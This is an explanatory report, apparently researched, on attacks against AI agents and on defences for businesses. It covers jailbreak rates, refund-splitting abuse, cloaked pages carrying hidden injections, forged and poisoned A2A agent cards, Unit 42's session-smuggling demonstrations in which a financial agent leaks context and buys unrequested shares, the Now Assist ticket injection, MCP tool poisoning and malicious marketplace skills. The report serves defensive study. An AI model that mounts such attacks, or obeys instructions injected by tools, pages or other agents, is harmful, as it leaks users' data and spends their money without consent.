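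All three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. This would be odd if the two tests differed only in the length of the conversation, so the choice of attacks probably explains part of the overall gap between single-turn and multi-turn results. Gradual escalation succeeded 20% of the time across all the models, the lowest rate of the five strategies compared, while role-play had the highest at 30%.

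These rates don't show how often a company's agent would take a harmful action. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add, and Cisco had deliberately chosen difficult prompts. Few of the tests involved tools. The rates are also per attack, and conversations averaged almost five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success may be higher. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

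### When the target is a company's own agent

GTG-1002 used Claude against other organisations. A customer-facing agent is a more direct target, because the company has already given it access to customer records or payments and lets strangers talk to it. The attacker doesn't have to steal an account, and the company loses the data or the money.

Suppose a shop's support agent can look up orders and give refunds of up to $50 without human approval. Someone might pretend to be a customer who has lost access to their email and ask the agent for the delivery address on an order. Someone else might get $400 by requesting eight $50 refunds in separate chats, when a single $400 request would have needed human approval. A third person might argue for an hour to get an exception that the agent refused at first.

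The model's trained refusals are little help here because giving refunds is part of the agent's job. The same problem arises with an injected instruction to forward a document.

The developer's monitoring may not help much either. If the shop sends every chat through its own account with the developer, a dishonest customer's requests are mixed in with everyone else's. The shop therefore needs its own records of what each customer requests and receives. Ordinary software can require a login before the agent opens an order and apply the $50 limit to a customer's total refunds instead of to each request.

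A case in Anthropic's 2026 report resembles this kind of attack, but the attacker used prompt injection instead of a cover story. A Russian-speaking criminal put malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. The sandbox returned its credentials, including the vendor's keys to several AI providers' models. The criminal used the keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anyone who steals such keys can run attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name.

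### Verified access

Developers can check a user's identity outside the conversation. In a verified-access programme, also called trusted access, people or institutions prove who they are before the developer gives them capabilities that it withholds from the public. The model then doesn't have to decide whether someone who claims to be a security tester really is one.

Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Its classifiers, the models that check for dangerous requests, can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work. The same knowledge could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a classifier can't allow all the beneficial uses and block all the harmful ones. The argument applies to security work too, because testers and intruders look for the same weaknesses.

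Even a real security professional doesn't have permission to test every system. GTG-1002's operators lied about their employer and the purpose of the work, and checking their employment would have exposed only the first lie. Some attackers have genuine credentials. Anthropic found that one member of a Chinese-speaking spying group had interned at a security company. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws, from two of the companies they were extorting. A vetting programme could also ask for proof that the target's owner had agreed to the test. That would be a stronger safeguard, but it would delay each job.

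The checks also burden honest users. A large security firm can easily prove what it does, while a student or an independent researcher may have little to show. If they don't qualify, they may have to use a weaker model or one with fewer safeguards. Attackers can switch models too. One platform in Anthropic's biology cases automatically used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

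### Monitoring across sessions

A developer has to look at many sessions together to detect a job that someone has split up. It can link sessions by account, payment details or network address, then check whether the combined requests serve a harmful purpose. The pace and persistence of the activity can also reveal an attacker, as they apparently did with GTG-1002. But these methods only work once a pattern has built up, so some of the harm may already have happened.

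Attackers try to break the links between their sessions. One reseller in Anthropic's report put more than a dozen unrelated customers behind a single account, which makes it hard to tell who is doing what. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. A developer that blocks a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it. Bans don't always last either, and the operator of the platform that sent refused requests elsewhere was back within days.

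Monitoring also requires the developer to keep some record of what users ask. Anthropic considers such records necessary for offering advanced biological capabilities safely. To hide its users' requests, the same platform had used a service that stored no data. Honest security testers may want that kind of service too, because their prompts can describe weaknesses that a client hasn't fixed yet.

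## Bots that pose as legitimate AI agents to websites

If a website lets in any program that claims to be an AI agent, an attacker can get in without manipulating a real one. The attacker can write an ordinary bot, give it the name of a well-known assistant, and use it to try stolen passwords or buy up concert tickets.

Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025) explains that websites' bot defences used to let "good" bots, such as search engine crawlers, read pages but not submit anything. But an agent that books a hotel for a customer has to log in, fill in a form and pay. A site that keeps the old rule turns that customer away, but if it makes an exception for known agents, attackers have a reason to impersonate them.

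Radware was highly confident that attackers were already building and using bots that posed as agents from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it sells bot defences and its warning contains no counts. Akamai (2025), which also sells bot defences, reported more than 25 billion requests from AI bots to commerce sites, but that figure doesn't show how many came from impostors. Posing as a legitimate agent is clearly easy. It is much less clear how often attackers do it, because a site can only count the impostors that fail a check, and some agents provide nothing to check.

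### Names and addresses

The simplest way for a website to recognise an agent is by its user-agent string, a short text that browsers and bots send with each request to identify themselves. Senders can write anything in this string, so it doesn't prove who they are. In November 2025, Radware listed Anthropic's ClaudeBot and xAI's web crawler as bots that sites could identify only by this string. Both collect pages instead of acting for a user, but an impostor can copy an agent's name just as easily.

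Genuine agents don't always identify themselves by name either. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) ran six web agents on test sites with different defences. A filter that blocked known bot names didn't stop any of them.

A site can also compare the visitor's network address with a list that the agent's provider publishes. This is stronger evidence, because an impostor who forged the address wouldn't receive the site's replies. Radware warned that an attacker could pass as ChatGPT by copying its user-agent string and using a home internet connection, but that would work only on a site that didn't check the address against OpenAI's list.

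An IP address that matches an agent provider's list only shows which network the request came from. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, where several customers may share an address or use it one after another. If the list includes such addresses, an attacker who rents a server from the same cloud company might get one of them.

Other genuine agents never use a listed address. An agent on someone's laptop uses that person's internet connection. Fayolle and colleagues also found that two cloud services, Browser Use and Skyvern, sent visits through residential connections. A site that allows only listed addresses would block these agents.

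### Behaviour

A site can also examine how a visitor's browser is set up and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested this by having seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. A classifier trained to tell the agents from the students and from one another had an F1 score of 0.82 using only the browser's settings. F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1. With behaviour, the classifier scored above 0.999 and detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

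The near-perfect score probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on visits to the same site by the same agents doing the same tasks. They also warn that future agents may behave more like people.

Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six of their agents by combining network, request and browser data from a single visit. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also found that agents imitate human browsers imperfectly. One agent sent inconsistent technical information in 89% of its requests.

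These methods can identify the software, but not who is using it or why. Anyone can download an open-source agent such as Browser Use, so a criminal's copy may look exactly like a customer's.

Puzzles and automatic browser checks don't settle whether an agent is legitimate. Radware advises sites to challenge every automated visitor that tries to log in or pay. But in Fayolle and colleagues' tests, the open-source agent OpenClaw passed every challenge, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent got stuck on Cloudflare's Turnstile, a check that runs in the background. A shop that relied on Turnstile might therefore have blocked a genuine customer's agent and admitted one that anyone could run.

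### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. The operator signs requests with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* divides the process into three steps.

The operator first publishes its public key in a file on its own domain, such as assistant.example. The file has a fixed location by default, so websites can find it.

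The second step is signing. When the agent requests a page from shop.example, the operator's software adds three headers (lines of information sent with the request). One gives the location of the public key. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and the times when the signature was created and will expire. The third contains the signature. The format comes from HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard published in February 2024.

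In the third step, the shop, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. It can save the key for later visits. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part of the request or used a different private key. An impostor can still claim to be assistant.example, but can't produce a valid signature for a new request without assistant.example's private key.

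An impostor may be able to reuse an old signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft, requires the signature to cover the shop's domain but not the page or the contents of an order. If a signature covers only the domain, anyone who obtained the signed request, perhaps from a poorly protected log, could use the signature for a different request to the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). An agent can also sign the page address and a digest of the contents, which is a short code that changes if the contents do. A shop that accepts payments should require both.

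If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the file but can't alert websites directly. A site that has saved the old public key will keep accepting it until the saved copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

Meunier and Major recommend treating a request as "unverified" rather than genuine or fake if the site can't fetch the key. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests don't have one.

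### Who signs requests

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group that October. The group adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026, but it is still a draft and could change. The draft's two editors work for Cloudflare and Google. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in bots identifying themselves because it sells bot filtering and runs a service that lets sites charge AI crawlers for access.

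Some large companies already sign requests from their agents, as the table shows.

| Company | What it signs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT Agent | In November 2025, some of its other bots still relied on published addresses |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, which visits sites for users | Google calls this experimental |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents | Uses a key for the whole service, with separate keys for customers planned |
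| Meta | Some requests from Muse, its personal assistant, and from a search crawler | Only a small number of requests so far, with no announcement |

The Meta entry is based on a LinkedIn post by Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-management company DataDome. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) says the signatures began around 12 October. Until then, Muse had shopped for people from cloud servers without identifying itself, so shops had trouble telling it from impostors. Segura says sites still need other ways to detect it.

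Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google similarly wants sites to keep using network addresses, domain lookups and user-agent strings as their main checks on its agents. For now, a shop that accepted only signed requests would reject many genuine agents.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An attacker can register a new domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures, so the site still needs to know which domains belong to companies it trusts. Cloudflare therefore requires operators to register before it treats their traffic as verified.

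Even a trusted domain may not identify the person or company using the agent. Amazon's service key shows that a request came through Amazon, but not which customer sent it. A criminal could open an account with a real agent provider and send requests with genuine signatures, without impersonating anyone. Fingerprint's *Detectable Bots Directory* also lists a web scraper among the signed bots, which a publisher may want to block even after confirming its identity.

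A signature doesn't prove the user's consent either. If someone takes over a customer's account with an agent provider, the provider may sign the thief's requests. It would also sign a manipulated agent's requests, for example if a prompt injection on a product page made a shopping agent order ten pairs of headphones instead of one.

This matters most for payments. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa on Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay, both based on the same kind of signature. Agent Pay later carried the first card payment initiated by an agent in the Netherlands. These schemes help a shop recognise a known agent, but a safe payment also requires that the cardholder agreed to the purchase.

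An agent can also sign other information, such as a statement that its user approved the order. Meunier and Major point out that such a statement is only as trustworthy as the party making it. If a prompt injection has changed the order, the agent may still report that the user approved it. For an expensive purchase, the shop or bank should therefore show the amount and recipient to the cardholder and ask for approval through a channel that the agent doesn't control.

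### Pages that only agents see

Websites can also deceive agents by recognising them and sending them a different page from the one people see. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how an attacker could use this to give an agent hidden instructions. A person who opens the same link can't find these instructions even by reading the page's code, as they could with white text on a white background.

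Agents are good targets for this because copies of the same agent tend to look more alike than people's browsers do. If the attacker can also work out which model the agent uses, they can choose an injection known to work on that model.

Sites can have good reasons to give agents different content, such as a simpler page that loads faster, and Meunier and Major include this among the uses of Web Bot Auth. But a signature also makes it easier for a dishonest site to recognise an agent. An operator could limit this by signing only when a site needs to verify the agent, for example before a login or payment. This would help only a little if the site could already recognise the agent from its browser or behaviour.

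Scans of the public web may miss these attacks. A site that showed an injection only to shopping agents could have sent Common Crawl's crawler a clean page, so neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Google would have found it.

After a suspicious purchase, investigators could visit the page with both the agent and an ordinary browser and compare the results. But prices and advertisements change between visits, so a difference wouldn't prove an attack, and the attacker could have removed the injection by then. A company can avoid this by having the harness save each page exactly as the agent received it, at least for tasks that involve payments or private data.

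## Forged and manipulated messages between agents

An agent can also take instructions from another agent, for example when a procurement agent asks a payments agent to pay a supplier. The request may come from an impostor, someone may have changed it or sent it again, or the procurement agent may itself be manipulated. Proof of the sender's identity protects the payments agent only against impostors.

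### How agents find and instruct one another

Within one system, an orchestrator agent splits a job into parts and gives each part to a sub-agent, such as a research agent or an email agent. One company usually controls all the agents. According to Chu, the sub-agents carry out the orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently.

Agents from different organisations can delegate work to each other through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common standard. MCP, by contrast, connects an agent to tools. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support the protocol.

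Suppose a company's planning agent delegates a flight booking to an airline's agent. The planning agent first fetches the airline agent's card, a public file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. The card is normally at a fixed location on the airline's domain, but the planning agent could also find it in a catalogue or in its own settings. The planning agent then sends a message, and the airline's agent usually opens a task with its own ID. Another ID links related tasks and messages into a session, so later messages can build on earlier ones. The airline's agent may ask for the departure city before it returns a result. The planning agent cannot inspect the airline agent's model, memory or tools.

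The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes some identity checks compulsory and leaves others to whoever builds the agents.

| Step | Rule in A2A | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to a remote agent | The connection must be encrypted in production, and the client should check the server's certificate | Whether the company that owns the domain deserves trust |
| Reading its card | The provider may sign the card, and the client should verify a signature before trusting it | Whether to accept an unsigned card |
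| Accepting a request | The remote agent must authenticate every request by the method its card declares | What an authenticated client may do, which each agent's owner decides |
| Receiving a message twice | The remote agent may use the message's ID to detect duplicates | Whether it actually does |
| Acting on a message | The agent must validate the input's parameters | Whether a correctly formatted request serves the user |

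### False agents and forged cards

An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. A client that accepts the copy will send its tasks, and any confidential data in them, to the attacker. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, someone who alters a card could also remove a login requirement or add skills that the real agent doesn't have.

A signature exposes these changes. It works much as in Web Bot Auth, except that the provider signs the card instead of each request, and both sides first convert the card to the same standard format. The signature still works after the card has passed through a catalogue or been stored for a week, whereas encryption protects only the connection over which the client fetched the card.

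The client also has to get the public key from a source it trusts. A2A allows the signature to include a web address for the key, so an attacker could sign a forged card with their own key, give their own address, and pass the check. As with signed web requests, the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Ghumare makes the same point in the second part of the guide.

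Even a genuine agent card can be dangerous, because the client's model may read it when choosing an agent. LevelBlue, a security company, describes a card with instructions for the model to choose its agent for every task and send that agent all the user's sensitive data. The malicious agent could also return false results for the user or another agent to act on. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) also describes how instructions in a card can reach the model's context. The attacker could sign either card truthfully under their own name. A company can reduce this risk by letting its agents choose only from an approved list and by keeping the cards' free text out of the model's context.

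Attackers can also forge messages within a single system. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that they can change the fields that dashboards and other agents use to identify where a message came from. The harness should therefore fill in the sender's name from the connection it has authenticated instead of copying the name from the message.

### Altered and repeated messages

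An attacker who can't pose as the procurement agent might still change one of its messages. Encryption prevents this while the message travels between two machines, but a gateway or another agent may decrypt it and pass it on. Anyone who controls that intermediary can change the amount or the supplier's bank account. The card's signature doesn't help because it covers only the card. To detect such changes, the procurement agent would have to sign the payment request, and the payments agent would have to check that signature.

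An attacker who records a signed request to pay $4,000 can also resend it, and the supplier may get paid twice. The payments agent can prevent this by keeping a list of the message IDs it has processed and refusing any repeats. The ID must be part of what the sender signs, or the attacker could replace it. If each message has an expiry time, the agent can remove its ID from the list after that time.

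Duplicates also happen without an attacker. A2A allows an agent to deliver the same notification more than once, and an agent that never received a reply might repeat its request under a new ID. Before a payment goes out, ordinary software should therefore also check whether the company has already paid the invoice.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes insecure communication between agents among its ten main risks for agent systems. The entry covers forged agent descriptions and altered or replayed messages. In the next two cases, every message came from the agent that appeared to send it, so none of these techniques was needed.

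### Agent session smuggling

In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described an attack called agent session smuggling. One agent delegates a task to another, which sends back extra instructions during the session before returning the expected answer. The user normally sees only that answer.

The researchers built a financial assistant that delegated work to a malicious research assistant. The user asked for their portfolio and then for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request on, and the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them and gradually revealed its instructions, a description of its tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log contains 17 entries between the request for news and the final answer.

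In the second demonstration, the research assistant persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had never asked for. The user still received the news summary. The attack assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, which they could have learned from the first attack.

A2A explicitly allows an agent to ask for more information during a task, so a company can't simply block all questions. A malicious agent also gets several chances in a session because it can read each reply and adjust its next message, whereas a malicious web page usually has to work as written.

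Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in use. Its two demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it would succeed. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, since the attacker must first get the victim to connect to a malicious agent. But a company's own agents can still harm it, as Now Assist shows.

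### Now Assist

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests, and its Now Assist platform adds AI agents that can ask one another for help. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed that an ordinary user could exploit this by writing instructions in a support ticket.

Costello gave an administrator two agents that came with ServiceNow. One could read and categorise tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and put malicious instructions in one of that user's tickets. When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, it called on the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

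The attacker's user account had no access to the confidential ticket, but the administrator did. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who starts the conversation, even when they read text written by someone else. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user administrator rights and was also able to send data out by email.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Customers can prevent the attack by changing their settings. They can put agents in separate teams so that the one that reads tickets can't call the one that changes records. They can also require a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. AppOmni says the attack works only when tools run without such approval.

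But the default settings had put the agents in one team and made them available to each other, often without customers realising it. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Each customer has to find and change the risky settings, whereas with EchoLeak customers had to rely on Microsoft for a fix. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such problems, but anyone with access to the settings can check AppOmni's claims about them.

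### Do agents obey other agents more readily?

Some evidence suggests that models do things for an agent that they would refuse to do for a person. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* reports results from a study called *The Dark Side of LLMs*: 41.2% for direct prompt injection, 52.9% for attacks through a document store and 82.4% for requests from another agent. It presents these as success rates, but they match 7, 9 and 14 out of 17, so they may be the shares of 17 models that failed each test. If so, the 82.4% doesn't mean that four out of five malicious messages succeed.

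*PowerBench* (2026) found a bias in the opposite direction. Models refused requests more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent than when the same requests came from a human, especially when the request would shift power. For requests to seize power, the bias against agents was stronger when the target was an individual (0.61) than when it was a society (0.28), because models often refused to help both humans and agents take over a society.

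These results may be compatible. A model might be suspicious of an unknown AI that asks for help gaining power, yet still follow a routine instruction that seems to come from a colleague.

Other experiments tested whether the sender's authority affects compliance. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), agents based on 16 models received requests that claimed authority from various senders. The agents acted on them at similar rates whichever sender the text named. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) assigned different statuses to two agents and had one make an unsafe request to the other. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status, which is a concern for sub-agents that take orders from an orchestrator. But one of the requests was for a dirty joke, so the finding may not apply to payments.

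A company can't know from these experiments how its own agents will behave. It could test them by giving an agent the same forbidden request twice, once from a user and once from another agent, and repeating the comparison with different tasks and wording.

### How a compromise spreads

A manipulated agent can pass on the attacker's instructions in its normal messages, so the attacker doesn't need access to the connections between agents. Chu describes an experiment in which one malicious image, given to a single agent, jailbroke more than a million others as agents passed it on. Similar attacks have spread through text. An attack can't spread as far in a company with five agents, but the attacker may need to reach only the one that can make payments.

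*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) studied this in a system of four agents. A supervisor coordinated the work, a researcher gathered information, a validator checked it and an executor took the final action. The tests covered 60 tasks, using three random seeds, with malicious content planted in the system's memory. Without defences, the attack reached the executor every time.

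The researchers then added an authorisation check before execution. The attack still fooled the validator in every trial, but the rate of unsafe actions fell to zero. A security team that looked only at the final actions would have missed the validator's failure. The check also can't block a harmful action that its rules allow. Adding an observer reduced false alarms about hijacked agents from 49% to 7%, which matters because people tend to ignore a system that is wrong half the time.

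*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites earlier research in which greater trust between agents improved their work but also exposed more information than necessary. The paper proposes calculating a trust score for each agent and withdrawing permissions when the score falls. This could contain an agent that starts behaving strangely, but an agent with a good record might still do serious damage before its score falls.

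Investigators also need to find out where a harmful instruction started. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) traces one case in which an agent falsely claimed authority and told another to send emails without asking the user. The second agent's log would show an email that the user hadn't approved, but not who had planted the instruction. A company therefore needs to keep the messages between agents and link them to the resulting actions.

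### What the remedies can and can't do

Signed cards and mutual authentication, in which both agents prove their identity, make it much harder for a stranger to pose as a trusted agent. A2A supports mutual authentication through certificates. But if the research assistant in Unit 42's demonstration had been a trusted partner's agent that someone had manipulated, it would have passed both checks.

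The receiving agent should therefore treat other agents' messages as untrusted data, even when it knows who sent them. Ordinary software can enforce this if the expected answer is simple. For example, a payments system could accept an invoice number and an amount and discard everything else. A news summary has to contain free text, so the model may still find instructions in it. Unit 42 suggests comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts too far from it. That might catch a share purchase during a request for news, but a question about the user's investments could look relevant enough to pass.

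Another remedy is to pass the original user's authority along the chain of agents, so that an agent can't do more than the person it is working for. This would stop an ordinary employee from using a powerful agent to read files the employee can't open, but it wouldn't have stopped the Now Assist attack, where the agents were already using the administrator's authority. Those agents would also have needed limits based on their task, since categorising one ticket doesn't require access to another.

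An agent using A2A can pause during a task to ask its client for more authority. The client can pass the request back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent in between could otherwise read it. According to Ghumare, the approval also shouldn't automatically cover later messages in the same task.

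The person giving final approval still has to understand what they are approving. But the agent that needs permission writes the explanation, and a manipulated agent can write a false one. As with expensive card purchases, the confirmation should happen outside the agents' control. Unit 42 suggests a fixed screen in the application. That screen should take its details from the pending payment rather than from an agent's description of it.

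## Poisoned tools, skills and memory

Tools and saved memories stay with the agent, so an attacker who corrupts one can influence every later task that uses it, whereas a forged message usually affects only one task. Companies tend to check a tool once, before they install it, and many agents save memories without any check.

### How an agent learns about a tool

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and it has since become the usual way to connect agents to business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. An MCP server provides the tools. The server is a program that may run on the user's computer or on someone else's, and a client in the harness communicates with it.

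Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the current rules for this exchange. The client first asks the server for a list of its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool needs, such as a city name for a weather tool. The harness normally adds the list to the model's context, and the model chooses a tool by comparing the descriptions with the user's request. The client then sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

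The model receives only the tool's description, which is text from whoever wrote the server, and not the tool's code. An injected email reaches the model only if the agent opens it, but a tool description can be in the context from the first step of every session. Tool descriptions are also supposed to contain directions, so a harmful direction is less conspicuous there.

A server can add annotations to a tool, such as a hint that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that most of these hints help a client decide whether to ask the user to confirm a call. A dishonest author could label a tool that deletes files as read-only so that the client runs it without asking. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, but each company has to decide which servers to trust. That choice matters because,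 as the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification warned, tools amount to arbitrary code execution.

### Harmful descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. For example, the attacker might write in a currency converter's description that every conversion requires a copy of the user's contact list. The model may treat this as a normal step in using the tool and supply the list. *MCPTox* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming the attack.

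A malicious tool can affect an agent even if the user never uses it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) tested tool descriptions that changed how agents used other, harmless tools, and descriptions that promoted their own tool as the best choice. Both types succeeded more than 70% of the time. But the researchers ran each attack only ten times per case, and seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

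*MCPTox* also found that injections written for other kinds of content worked much less often in tool descriptions. A model's score against poisoned emails and web pages, as in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, is therefore a poor guide to how it handles poisoned tools.

A person can read a tool's description before approving the tool, if the harness shows the full text. But MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. It recommends that servers notify clients of changes if they have declared support for doing so, but a malicious server can ignore this. The list may also depend on the credentials in the request, so a reviewer using an administrator's account might not get the same descriptions as the agent.

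### The fake Postmark tool

In 2025 a developer published a lookalike package and changed it after approval. Postmark, an email-sending service, maintained an MCP server on GitHub. The developer copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of software packages. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer.

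Koi, the security company that reported the attack, says its software flagged the package because the new version behaved differently. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days later. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding their users' email.

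Nobody knows how much email the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them were in active use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, which is little more than one week at Koi's rate. The number of organisations could also be lower than Koi's estimate because one company's systems may download the same package many times. Koi names no victims, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

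Checking the developer's reputation wouldn't have helped much, because he used his real name and his GitHub profile listed plenty of legitimate projects. Asking Postmark which package was its own would have been better, but even that wouldn't protect a company if a genuine publisher later turned dishonest or lost control of its account.

The model could not have detected the attack either. It wrote an ordinary email, called the tool and received confirmation that the email had been sent. The tool's code added the extra recipient after the call, so a filter that checked the agent's entire context would have found nothing wrong.

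After installation, a lookalike can also receive calls meant for another server's tool. Two MCP servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the servers' own names don't have to be unique, so the specification recommends that clients add a separate identifier to each tool's name.

### Flaws in honest servers

A tool can also be dangerous because its author made a mistake. MCP requires servers to validate inputs, control access, rate-limit tool calls and sanitize outputs. A server that does none of this can still connect and appear to work normally.

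SecurityWeek reports that the July 2026 version of MCP leaves more of this work to developers and platform operators, and that companies have 12 months to adapt. For example, MCP has no sessions of its own, so a server that keeps a shopping cart gives the model an ID for the cart, and the model includes it in later calls. The specification recommends that the server check on each call that the caller is allowed to use that cart. If the developer leaves out this check, a customer who obtains someone else's cart ID may be able to change that person's order.

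Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which summarises a Cisco report, mentions flaws in the MCP ecosystem that let attackers run their own code. It also describes how an agent using GitHub's MCP server read a malicious issue, a type of bug report that outsiders can often submit, and followed hidden instructions to leak data from private repositories. This was an indirect injection, and a server with no bugs could have passed the same text to the agent.

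### Skills in public marketplaces

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts that the agent can run. The agent initially gets only the skill's name and a short description, and loads the full instructions when a task seems to match. Anthropic's Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Within three months, community registries listed more than 98,000 of them, usually with no security review. Unlike a tool on a remote MCP server, a skill runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

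Defences that try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data don't suit skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that a skill consists of a stranger's instructions that the agent is meant to follow. A malicious skill may just add a few harmful instructions to the legitimate ones.

Attackers began using the marketplaces almost immediately. The best-known campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted users of the OpenClaw agent through its marketplace, ClawHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills there. Of these, 335 included instructions to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs, disguised as a prerequisite. The listings included a cryptocurrency wallet tracker and a YouTube summariser. According to SC Media, a Koi researcher and his OpenClaw assistant had audited every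 skill on the site.

Other researchers have counted malicious skills in different ways. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), for example, reports only cases that its researchers confirmed by hand.

| Count | Where | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's audit, from The Hacker News | ClawHub, early 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | Audit of every listed skill |
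| Liu and colleagues | Two community registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | Pattern search, test runs and manual review |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | An archived copy of ClawHub | Not stated | 76 | Manual review of some flagged skills |
| Etteib and colleagues | Three marketplaces, 2026 | 134,934 | 131 | Automated scan and manual review of 359 flagged skills |

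Reported shares of malicious skills range from 12% in Koi's audit to about 0.1% for Etteib and colleagues, partly because a few attackers upload the same skill repeatedly. One actor who imitated well-known brands uploaded 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkills* (2026) removed identical copies from that set, leaving 100 of 157 skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also traced most of them to a few large campaigns. A single campaign can therefore greatly change a marketplace's percentage, and upload counts don't measure how many people installed the skills.

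The larger scans probably also missed some attacks. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to raise few false alarms, and in a laboratory test it caught only 11 of 21 planted attacks. They left 121 of the 359 flagged skills out of their results because the reviewers couldn't agree on them.

Of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 were convincingly disguised. Most of these either stole credentials or installed malware. One was presented as a secure way to back up credentials but uploaded the user's private keys.

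ClawHub responded to the first reports by scanning skills for malware. But between February and May 2026, Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Koi's software, found five malicious skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked. Another company had publicly reported one of them in March, yet anyone could still download it in mid-May. Its malicious file was so large that some scanners would have skipped it. ClawHub deleted all five after Palo Alto Networks reported them.

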